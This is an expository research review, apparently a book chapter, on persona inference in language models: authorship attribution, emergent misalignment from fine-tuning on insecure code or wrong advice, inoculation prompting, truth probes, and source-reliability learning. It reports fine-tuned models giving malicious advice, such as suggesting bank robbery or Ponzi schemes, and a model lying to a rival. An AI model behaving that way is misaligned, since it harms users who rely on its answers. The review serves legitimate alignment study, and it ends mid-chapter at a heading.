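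A model may identify a writer partly from the topic rather than the style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 new papers on language processing and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the topic. At least one was an author of the paper 12% of the time, rising to 53% when the model saw the title and abstract. When it got the full text and had to name an author, it succeeded 76% of the time, so knowing who works on a topic explains only part of its success. But a full text also contains clues other than style, such as citations of the writer's own work. Among public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the rest.

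A rewriting test comes closer to separating style from content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise each author's style while preserving the content. On private reviews by six researchers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon in identifying the author fell from about 41% to 15%. On stories, Argon's accuracy fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%. Style, or at least wording, seems to matter a great deal in reviews, whereas models may still be able to identify a story's author from its subject and plot after a rewrite.

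### Whether the models' explanations are sound

Piper found the models' reasons for naming her "often absolute nonsense". Claude's reason was that effective altruists, who try to do good as efficiently as possible, famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. ChatGPT's was that her college essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy for a living. She thinks the models detect small habits of prose and then invent detective-style deductions to justify their answers.

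The newer models' explanations are more reliable as statements of fact. When Desai and colleagues had Argon check explanations for 2,000 ICML reviews against web searches, it found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. Explanations for correct guesses tended to include specific evidence, such as references to earlier work, while those for wrong guesses tended to include remarks about the review's layout.

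A model's explanation can include a true statement about an author that played no part in its answer. Desai and colleagues tested one kind of stated reason in a related task, judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before chatbots existed as proof that a text was human. But the date seldom decided the verdict. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on the prose changed, about as many as when they reran the same prompt.

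### From recognising a writer to writing like one

Under the simulation account, a model should be able to use what it knows about a writer to imitate them as well as to recognise them. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked it who had written them. It recognised at least one of its own imitations for 74 of the 166 users it knew well and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 users it neither knew nor had identified. The model's knowledge of the users clearly affected what it wrote, though human readers might not find the imitations convincing.

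Fine-tuning can draw on such knowledge even when no one names a writer. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from a book by the naturalist John James Audubon, such as "Canvas backed Duck" for the canvasback. None of the training examples were about history, but the trained model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention that it gave the number of US states as 38.

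The United States had that number of states from 1876 to 1889. Audubon finished *The Birds of America* in 1838, when there were 26, so in this answer at least, the model was imitating a roughly nineteenth-century speaker rather than one from the date of its source.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which reuses the experiment's materials, reports a much weaker effect in an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and no significant effect in the small model Qwen3-8B. Weaker models may not connect the names closely enough with their period. Betley and colleagues also compiled a list of Audubon's names that are still in use, which are useful for comparison because a speaker from either century could have used them.

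### Wrong advice and a bad character

Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Bad expert advice has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 questions, mostly from other areas.

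The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, but the grading rules may explain this. Graders set aside absurd answers as incoherent, and training on obviously wrong advice produced more of them. For health, mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the training answers were subtly wrong.

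Later studies measured how often this happens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and 34.5% of the time after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of about 45% after wrong career advice, though they used a different model, questions and grader.

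### What sort of speaker would say this?

Marks and colleagues' idea that each training example is evidence about the speaker's character accounts for both the bird names and the bad advice.

Suppose a model initially gives a 98% chance that the assistant is a helpful professional, 1% that it is malicious and 1% that it is sarcastic (all figures here are invented). The professional gives a wrong medical answer 2% of the time, and the other two each do so 80% of the time. Multiplying each character's starting chance by its chance of giving the wrong answer, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the following.

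| Training examples | Helpful professional | Malicious | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| One wrong answer | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Two wrong answers | 3% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Two wrong answers that the user asked for | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Training adjusts the network to make the wrong answers more probable, without carrying out this sum explicitly. Strengthening a character that would give those answers is an efficient way to do that, and it also strengthens the character's other traits. Similarly, a speaker who calls a canvasback a "Canvas backed Duck" probably lives in the nineteenth century, and such a speaker would also say the United States has 38 states.

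Wang and colleagues found signs of these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Jiao and colleagues applied to chess, to find features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Amplifying the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned copies reduced their misalignment.

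None of the ten features they singled out resembles a well-meaning adviser who doesn't know medicine. That may be because the search selected features for their effect on malicious answers. The consistency of the wrong answers could also play a part. An ignorant adviser who is right half the time would give 20 wrong answers in a row only about once in a million tries, while someone who knows the right answers could easily avoid them every time. But consistency can't be the full explanation, because some misalignment also came from a data set with only a quarter of its answers wrong, which a careless adviser could have produced.

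### Asking for the bad output

The table's last row shows why a model learns something different when the user asks for a wrong answer. A helpful professional may well supply one on request, so the answer no longer distinguishes the professional from the villain. (The example assumes that all three comply 80% of the time.) Betley and colleagues saw this with their insecure code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

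Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and left it out when they tested the model. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, though the models still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. The instruction describes a bad character instead of requesting bad work, but the effect on the inference is similar. Because the examples fit the character described in the prompt, they are little evidence of what the assistant is like without that prompt.

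The meaning of the instruction matters. One that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded one without that detail did not. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to answer in Spanish whenever its instructions said "You are Bob." They then put that sentence in front of new training examples written in capitalised Spanish. The model learned to use capitals but did not learn to speak Spanish in general. The sentence did not have this effect before the model had learned who Bob was. A matching experiment with Alice, who used capitals, worked less well.

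Tan and colleagues describe the mechanism without mentioning characters. An instruction that already elicits the behaviour makes the training examples less surprising, so there is less need for training to change the model as a whole. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues report that instructions which elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly also prevent it better, as this explanation predicts. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its standard instructions often failed to elicit the behaviour, possibly because the model refused, and that asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

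In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), models trained with a refined version of the method still misbehaved when explicitly asked to.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar prompts. Before fine-tuning the model, they measured how far its activations for each of 822 questions from real chatbot users were from its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice (−1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking). Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they instead prompted a model to act evil, distance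 made no difference.

This is strong evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona, but weaker evidence against a partial shift, in which training makes the bad character more probable mainly in situations like those in the training data. Distance from the training data predicts where the change will appear, but not what it will be. For example, it doesn't explain why training on old bird names leads to answers about 38 states, or why training on wrong car advice leads to answers about bank robbery.

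*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona explanation. It found that, in one open-weight model, bad data from four unrelated fields drew on the same small set of directions, which existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased the broad misalignment. This fits the persona explanation, because someone who gives bad advice about everything is more likely to be a bad character than someone who gives bad advice only about cars. But data from more fields may also lie closer to more of the test questions, so Li and colleagues' explanation could predict the same result.

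Some results are hard to explain by simply saying that the model learns to act like a villain. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still infers malice from such answers. The "evil assistant" instruction helps here too, but this supports their explanation only indirectly. Paulo and colleagues found that a safety classifier's harmfulness ratings poorly predicted an example's effect. Removing one fifth of the bad career advice lowered misalignment by about 5 percentage points, while removing a different fifth raised it by nearly 10. The most influential examples also varied from model to model.

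### A recognised writer can still be wrong

A peer reviewer's name gives a model information about the reviewer's training and past work, which may make the review more credible. It does not show whether a particular criticism in the review is correct, and Desai and colleagues did not test that. The bird-name model gave a false answer about the present because it had correctly inferred the century from its training data.

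Models can also misidentify a writer from style. When Desai and colleagues asked models which company's AI had written a text, the three best attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Anthropic has accused the developers of both of training on Claude's output, which would explain why the styles are similar. Someone who copies an expert's style may mislead a model in the same way.

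Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can respond to errors even when the writing sounds technical, since subtly wrong advice made GPT-4o misaligned and correct advice did not. The wrong answers might have carried some other trace of the instruction to be wrong. But a reasoning model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers of its own, so such traces are not necessary for misalignment. GPT-4o had written both the correct and the incorrect advice, so it could probably recognise many of the errors. The result may not extend to subjects that a model knows less well.

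## An arithmetic experiment with truthful and untruthful speakers

Pretraining text doesn't label its statements as true or false, yet a linear probe can often detect from a model's activations whether a statement the model has just read is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* and tested it on data they built. They count a text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts on the subject accept.

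No source is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true in general by imitating one trusted author. But reliable sources may resemble each other. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts. A model that groups such sources together can predict that one of them will be right even on a subject that source doesn't cover in the training data. Joshi and colleagues call this shared character a truthful persona. They hypothesise that a model infers from the context whether the writer belongs to the group and continues the text accordingly. They add that this requires the truthful writers in the training data to have features in common.

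### Invented operators with two meanings

On the web, truth is tangled up with style and topic, so Joshi and colleagues used invented arithmetic. Each line of their data names a speaker and gives an equation, such as "A | 57 op1 36 = 13". Every operator has a true meaning and a false one. For op1 they are:

true answer = first digit of (x + 4) + first digit of (y + y)

false answer = last digit of (y + y) + first two digits of x

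Here x is 57 and y is 36, so x + 4 is 61 and y + y is 72. The true answer is 6 + 7 = 13 and the false answer is 2 + 57 = 59. For each operator, each speaker has a fixed probability of using the true meaning. This probability is between 0.8 and 1 if the speaker is truthful on that operator, and between 0 and 0.2 if not. A speaker with a probability of 0.9 writes 13 nine times out of ten and 59 otherwise.

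Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on equations by seven speakers, A to G, using four operators. The training data included all four operators for A, B and C but only the first three for D, E, F and G, so the networks had to predict how those four speakers would use the fourth operator, op4. D was untruthful on all three operators, G was truthful on all three, and E and F were mixed.

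The researchers built two versions of this world. In the grouped version, A and B were truthful on every operator and C was untruthful on all of them. In the ungrouped version, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap, so truthfulness on one operator was a poor predictor of truthfulness on the others.

If speakers are consistently truthful or untruthful across operators, their answers on some operators should help predict their answers on others. Suppose half the speakers use the true meaning 90% of the time on every operator and the other half 10% of the time. If a new speaker gives one true answer on each of three operators, the odds that the speaker is truthful are 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1, and the chance of a true answer on the fourth is about 90%. If truthfulness on each operator were instead independent of the rest, the chance would stay at 50%.

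The networks behaved much like this. In the grouped version, they favoured the true answer for G on op4 and the false one for D, with little variation over ten runs. For "57 op4 36", that means 11 after G's name and 39 after D's. The ungrouped version showed no clear pattern, and the networks even favoured the false answer for G. The speaker most like G in the training data had been truthful on two of the same operators but untruthful on op4.

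In a separate test with four speakers and up to 20 operators, Joshi and colleagues fitted a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the network was about to answer truthfully, then tested it on the rest. The probe did better when the speakers formed groups. This is weaker evidence, because the same four speakers appeared in both halves and the probe could have succeeded just by detecting their names.

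The label "true" is also arbitrary, since Joshi and colleagues assigned it to one of the two meanings at random. A network trained on the same equations with the labels swapped would learn exactly the same thing. It learns that there are two kinds of speakers and which kind each speaker is, but the equations contain no information about which kind is right.

The data also don't show how G behaves on op4, so a pretender who is right about three subjects and wrong about a fourth would get the same trust as G.

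### Both answers at once

A network could infer what kind of speaker it is imitating and then compute only that speaker's answer, or it could compute both the true and false answers and then select one. Joshi and colleagues fitted one probe to predict the true answer to an op4 equation from the network's last layer, just before it answered, and another to predict the false answer. Each probe predicted the first digit at which the two answers differ. They also fitted control probes to predict the answer an unrelated operator would give, to check whether the probes were doing the arithmetic themselves.

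| Speaker | True answer | Control | False answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (untruthful) | 92.7% | 47.8% | 96.4% | 24.6% |
| E (mixed) | 91.9% | 45.4% | 94.7% | 25.0% |
| F (mixed) | 97.8% | 45.3% | 90.8% | 25.0% |
| G (truthful) | 100% | 46.3% | 79.3% | 23.9% |

Probes could read both answers from the network's activations whoever was speaking, much as Maia-2 still represented threats on the board at beginner settings. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network stores both answers and then selects one to suit the speaker. The probe results support the claim that it stores both, but the selection step is an inference because the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the selected answer changed.

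*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar result in a task where a language model must report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The researchers scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes fitted only on the honest cases scored near zero with rivals, because they had learned to track the answer the model was supposed to give. Probes fitted on both honest and dishonest cases scored 1.000, even for a model that lied to the rival every time.

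### Questions that people often get wrong

To look for a truthful persona in a real language model, Joshi and colleagues used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text. GPT-3's answer that 1241 × 123 is 14812 is an ordinary mistake, which a better predictor of the same text would make less often.

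A model that predicts text better should produce more imitative falsehoods, and in 2021 the larger models were generally less truthful. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, even though "No comment" counted as truthful. A person with internet access answered 94% truthfully.

The trend with size has since ended. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve with size. Post-trained models still do much better than similarly capable base models, which fits the idea that post-training favours a more truthful persona.

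Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a small assistant model from Stanford. They fitted a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, using its activations before it had written any of the answer. The probe reached a weighted F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's picks for a category that really belong there, with recall, the share of the category that the probe finds:

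F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score is the average of this figure for truthful and untruthful answers, weighted by the size of each category. If 39% of the answers are truthful, tossing a coin scores about 51% and always predicting "untruthful" scores about 46%. So 65% is clearly better than guessing, but far from reliable.

The probe could use only the question, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that it relied on the question's style or false assumptions. For example, the TruthfulQA question "Who really caused 9/11?" reads like the start of a web page that answers it badly. The probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest categories, so it did not rely on topic alone. It might still have been detecting hard questions within a topic, which would not require a persona.

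### Training on true and false answers

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. They also fine-tuned a copy on false answers. The training and test questions covered unrelated facts. Learning that blood type has no effect on personality, for instance, doesn't help anyone work out that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate.

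Joshi and colleagues used two control data sets to test whether any practice at answering questions would have the same effect. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and MS MARCO contains questions people typed into a search engine. Unlike TruthfulQA's questions, these seldom have a popular wrong answer. Joshi and colleagues judged the answers with GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 trained to tell true answers from false ones, and also by hand. The last column shows their own judgements of answers to 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BigBench.

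| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training on true answers nearly doubled Alpaca's truthfulness on unrelated questions, and training on false answers almost eliminated it. The gain was nearly as large for whole groups of categories the researchers left out of training, such as health, law and finance. A quarter of the training questions was enough for the full effect, as one would expect if training mainly selects a persona the model already has.

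On the BigBench questions, though, scores were only 5 points higher after true answers. Each score had a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the drop after false answers is clear. Wang and colleagues later saw a similar effect in GPT-4o, where wrong advice about one subject affected answers about others.

The answers in the control data sets were mostly correct too, but training on them did not help. Persona inference can explain this. A doctor and a quack both know the capital of France, so the right answer doesn't tell them apart, but only the doctor is likely to be right about a popular medical myth. Persona inference doesn't explain why TriviaQA lowered the score from 39% to 24%. Perhaps training on short trivia answers made Alpaca less likely to reject a false assumption, but the experiment didn't test that.

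Whether a model generalizes what it learns also depends on how it is trained. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) tested whether models that learned an unsafe persona from medical advice also gave unsafe DIY advice, and found a regular relationship between the two across model families and sizes. But when training updated only a model's last three layers, the model could learn to give unsafe medical advice without becoming unsafe about DIY.

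The form of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did. Joshi and colleagues also trained on questions and answers, so their result may be better evidence about the assistant's character than about how a model sorts ordinary documents by type of author.

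### True answers have a style of their own

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the feature shared by truthful text might be superficial. They note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used six such features, including hedging and length, told true answers from false ones 69% of the time without using the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reached 79.6% accuracy on an older multiple-choice version of the benchmark with a few simple rules, also without using the questions.

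Alpaca may therefore have learned to open with "No" and to hedge. This would make more of its TruthfulQA answers true, and human judges would rightly mark them as true, but it would not help on questions where the popular belief is correct. If this were a large part of the explanation, we would expect the gain on BigBench to be small, as it is.

Models pick up this habit when trained to judge answers. The *Judging by the Cover* audit includes 131 questions whose false answers are hedged and start with a negation, while the true answers are plain assertions. After training on TruthfulQA, the small model Llama-3.2-3B classified only 27% of these correctly. Training on a cleaned set of 476 question pairs raised this to 45%, still worse than guessing. Someone pretending to be an expert could easily have fooled the model by sounding sceptical and careful.

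### Learning about truth without names or style

Each line in the arithmetic experiment begins with the speaker's name. Joshi and colleagues point out that a real model has to infer who is writing from the text. The tests with anonymous reviews showed that models can often do this, but not whether a model could learn to separate true from false statements without a name or a style to identify the speaker.

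It can, at least in a toy world. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a small network on pairs of facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a politician with his nationality. In 99% of the pairs, both facts were correct. In the rest, random answers replaced the correct ones. Knowing which kind of pair it is looking at helps the network predict the second answer. If a fraction ρ of the pairs are true and there are very many possible answers, the average saving is:

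saving in bits = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the pairs are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. Even with the smaller incentive, its activations began to separate true pairs from false ones after about 7,500 steps, and it became less confident in the correct second answer if the first had been wrong. The separation never appeared when every pair was true.

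Real models respond to errors in the same way. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B two false sentences about which languages people speak, it assigned the correct answer in the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Pushing its activations in the "true" direction raised that probability.

This removes the need for shared style, but it relies on errors occurring together. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues cite news articles in which two "certainly false" event mentions appear together about twice as often as chance would predict. However, such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report of a cancelled meeting would count as false, so the figure is weak evidence about unreliable authors. In the toy world, "true" means the most common answer in training, so a popular misconception would count as true.

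### Do truth signals carry over to new subjects?

If a single truthful persona covered every subject, one might expect a truth probe fitted on one subject to work on others. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have produced conflicting results. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. The probes worked across sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed when applied to biology or mathematics. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, reports that truth probes generalise well and that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

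*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. Its probes carried over well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.55) when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. One probe fitted on all the data did well everywhere. So there is a general truth signal as well as signals for particular subjects. But pushing activations along the general direction made answers slightly worse, while pushing along the subject-specific ones improved them. This counts against one general persona controlling how truthful a model is.

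The signal also depends partly on wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. Their probes were worse at separating true statements from false ones when the statements looked less like training text, even though they fitted new probes to the altered statements. A model may therefore be less able to recognise that a writer is reliable if the writer's prose is unusual.

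Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes labelled almost all statements containing "not" incorrectly, marking true ones as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers they worked well on statements with and without "not", which suggests that the early layers represent something close to wording and later layers represent something closer to truth. Even there, the truth directions were unreliable for statements that took several steps to check.

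The signal can also change with the role a model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 process a scripted conversation in which the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. On questions about chakras, the direction that had marked true answers now marked false ones, and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero. On general science questions, the direction still mostly marked true answers, and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth with the speaker.

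Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, which agrees with the first part of Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis. The result fits less well with a general untruthful persona, because the model imitated someone who was unreliable on one subject, chakras, but still knew basic science.

### Pretenders who agree with each other

Untruthful speakers in the arithmetic world are consistent, since they all use the same false meaning. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much that consistency matters. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured:

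share = P(correct solution) / (P(correct solution) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that just reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When they all followed one false rule, it scored 49%, so it had no preference for the truth. The pattern was the same in models of up to 3 billion parameters. If the false rule accounted for 80% of the solutions, a model preferred the wrong solution in 90% of comparisons. (One false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose a little ground to the correct answer, and Krestnikov can't explain why.)

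These models are small and the subject is narrow, but the result suggests a weakness in the truthful persona as a defence against people who only claim expertise. People who guess will contradict each other, which can help a model favour the correct answer, but homeopathy textbooks largely agree. If homeopaths also write like physicians, a model can distinguish the two groups only by their claims, and it needs evidence from outside those claims to determine which group is reliable.

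## Random tags that teach a model which source to believe

A source's record is one kind of outside evidence. If a source's earlier statements agreed with the rest of the training data, a model could give more weight to that source's new statements, even those that nothing else in the data confirms. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to do this.

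In their terms, a model internalises a statement to the extent that it treats the statement as true when it answers related questions. A model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome. An internalised claim affects a model's answers even when the prompt doesn't mention the source, whereas the network in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment only had to imitate a named speaker.

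Krasheninnikov (2024), in a short summary with the same title, gives an everyday example. A Wikipedia page states that "bgn" means Charles Darwin, and a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board, states that "qwe" means Marie Curie. People who know both sites would be more likely to believe the claim about Darwin. The experiment tests whether a language model also learns to favor the more reliable source.

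### Two stages of fine-tuning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced real sources with tags, which were random strings of six characters, so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about those sources. They also gave each of 4,000 famous people an alias, another random string. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Six questions covered each person's gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, using only the alias, as in "What did xyz do?"

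In stage one, the training data link each tag to whether its definitions are reliable. If the definition of xyz as Cleopatra carries the reliable tag, the training answers about xyz are true of Cleopatra ("Queen"), so using the definition helps the model predict them. If it carries the unreliable tag, the answers describe someone else, and using the definition makes the predictions worse. The definition and the questions are separate training examples, so the model has to connect them through its weights.

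Stage two contains only definitions, all for new aliases. Suppose one definition says that bgn is Darwin. The training data contains no questions about bgn, so the tag is the only clue to whether the definition is worth using.

| Stage | Tag on the definition | Questions and answers in training | Share of the 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reliable | Agree with the definition | 25% |
| One | Unreliable | Contradict the definition | 25% |
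| One | No definition | Use the alias | 10% |
| One | No definition | Use the real name | 10% |
| Two | Reliable | None | 8% |
| Two | Unreliable | None | 8% |
| Two | Never seen before | None | 8% |
| Neither | No definition | None | 6% |

After stage two, the researchers ask untagged questions such as "When was bgn born?" and compare the reply with the expected answer, here "19 century". The exact-match score is the share of replies that match an accepted answer. Because bgn is a meaningless string, its definition is neither true nor false, and the score measures only how far the model adopted that definition.

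Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight base model. They ran the experiment 20 times with different random seeds, drawing new aliases, tags and groups each time. In stage one, they trained the model on five of the six questions about each person and tested it on the sixth. Compared with aliases that had no definition, it did better on aliases with a reliable definition and slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable one. So it had internalised the unreliable definitions to some extent, even though they could only mislead it.

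After stage two, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases with the reliable tag than about aliases with the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". Some of each score comes from guessing, since half of the people are women and blind guesses about gender alone add about 8 percentage points. The model predicted the words of the definitions equally well under both tags, so it had learned both sets but made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag when answering questions.

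The researchers call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning is learning that changes how a system learns later, and it usually requires a purpose-built algorithm. One such algorithm, MAML, searches for starting parameters that make further training especially effective. In this experiment, ordinary next-word prediction had a similar effect, although nothing in stage two rewarded the model for it.

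### An unknown source can beat a reliable one

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly, "What is the name of xyz?" It was right less often than on the other questions, but its accuracy differed more between the two tags.

In this test, some definitions in stage two carried a third tag that was new to the model. Awkwardly, when asked for names, the model did better on the aliases with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers don't know why. When they trained on the data from both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

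On this test, the model relied less on a source with a bad record than on an unfamiliar one, but it didn't rely more on a source with a good record. If models trained on real text behave the same way, a pretender whose label has a bad record could recover by changing the label.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

In the main experiment, definitions with one tag were always correct and definitions with the other were always wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then added exceptions, so that definitions with the reliable tag were correct for only some aliases and definitions with the unreliable tag were wrong for the same share. When both tags were right half the time, they had no effect, and how much the model internalised a definition depended only on whether it agreed with the answers. The more the tags differed in reliability, the larger the gap in how much the model internalised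 their definitions.

At 95%, the tag mattered more than the evidence. The model internalised false definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than true ones under the mostly unreliable tag, even though it had seen five answers about each of these aliases, which should have been enough to show which definitions were false.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached, each of which matched one outlet's version. The researchers then asked the model to describe the other 20.

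| How often TechNews was right | How often BusinessNews was right | Model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

These figures look far more dramatic than a "small but significant" difference, perhaps partly because the model had to choose between two conflicting descriptions, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every case. Pythia, by contrast, saw only one definition of each alias. Berglund and colleagues tested only whether the model could recall the right description. Their early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

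Larger models showed more implicit meta-learning. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may partly reflect general knowledge, since a model must know facts about Socrates, such as where he lived, to use a definition that says an alias refers to him. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The evidence is less clear for T5-3B, a model with a different design, because its accuracy was falling during training and one of the two data sets showed no effect.

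The effect does not require pretraining or language. The researchers found a weak but statistically clear effect in a small network they trained from scratch on a game in which aliases stood for numbers. They also found the effect in a network that reads grids of handwritten digits, where the tag was a pattern of pixels.

The effect required the name to come last in the definition, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". If the name came before the alias, the effect disappeared when the researchers asked for the name. This is an instance of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Berglund and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014, but can't supply his name when asked who the mayor was. A model can therefore fail to use a fact from a reliable source because of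 the order in which the source states it.

### Why would a tag change learning?

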